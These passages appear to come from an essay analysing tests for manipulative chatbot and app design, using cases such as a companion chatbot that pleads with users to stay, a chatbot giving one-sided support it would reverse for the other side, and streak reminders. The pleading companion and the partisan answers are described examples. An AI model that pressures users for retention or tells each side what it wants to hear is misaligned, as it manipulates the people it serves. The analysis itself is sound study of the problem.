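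A chatbot that lets users leave seems harmless and passes three of the tests, but it may fail the content test. Suppose a provider's companion pleaded with users to stay, and the provider found that the pleas drove subscribers away and replaced them with a polite goodnight. The companion fails because the provider's interest in retention changed its reply, although another company's companion that sends the same goodnight out of respect for its users passes. This is a good reason to use the content test only alongside a check of whether the provider's goal conflicts with the user's.

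The man who wants support against his brother gets what he asked for, and the provider's goal has nothing to do with it. The chatbot's answer also passes the endorsement test, provided he remembers that he asked for a one-sided answer. But it fails the opinion test, because the chatbot would argue the opposite if his brother made the same request. An evaluator could correct for this by allowing one-sided answers that the chatbot labels as such. The effect test may still count against the answer, because he could talk himself into believing the case he asked for and never apologise.

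The daily reminder passes the content test only because that test covers just the app's answers, and the lessons are the same whether or not the company wants people back tomorrow. If the test covered every message, the reminder would fail, since the company sends it to increase use. Most people who install a language app want to practise and would endorse a nudge. Someone who has kept up a 400-day streak by repeating the easiest lesson every night might not endorse it. National Law Review lists streaks in a language-learning app among the rewards that users could switch off under the Digital Fairness Act, if the company could foresee compulsive or excessive use. A reminder that the learner had scheduled herself would presumably count as connected to her own activity, so the company wouldn't have to offer a switch for it.
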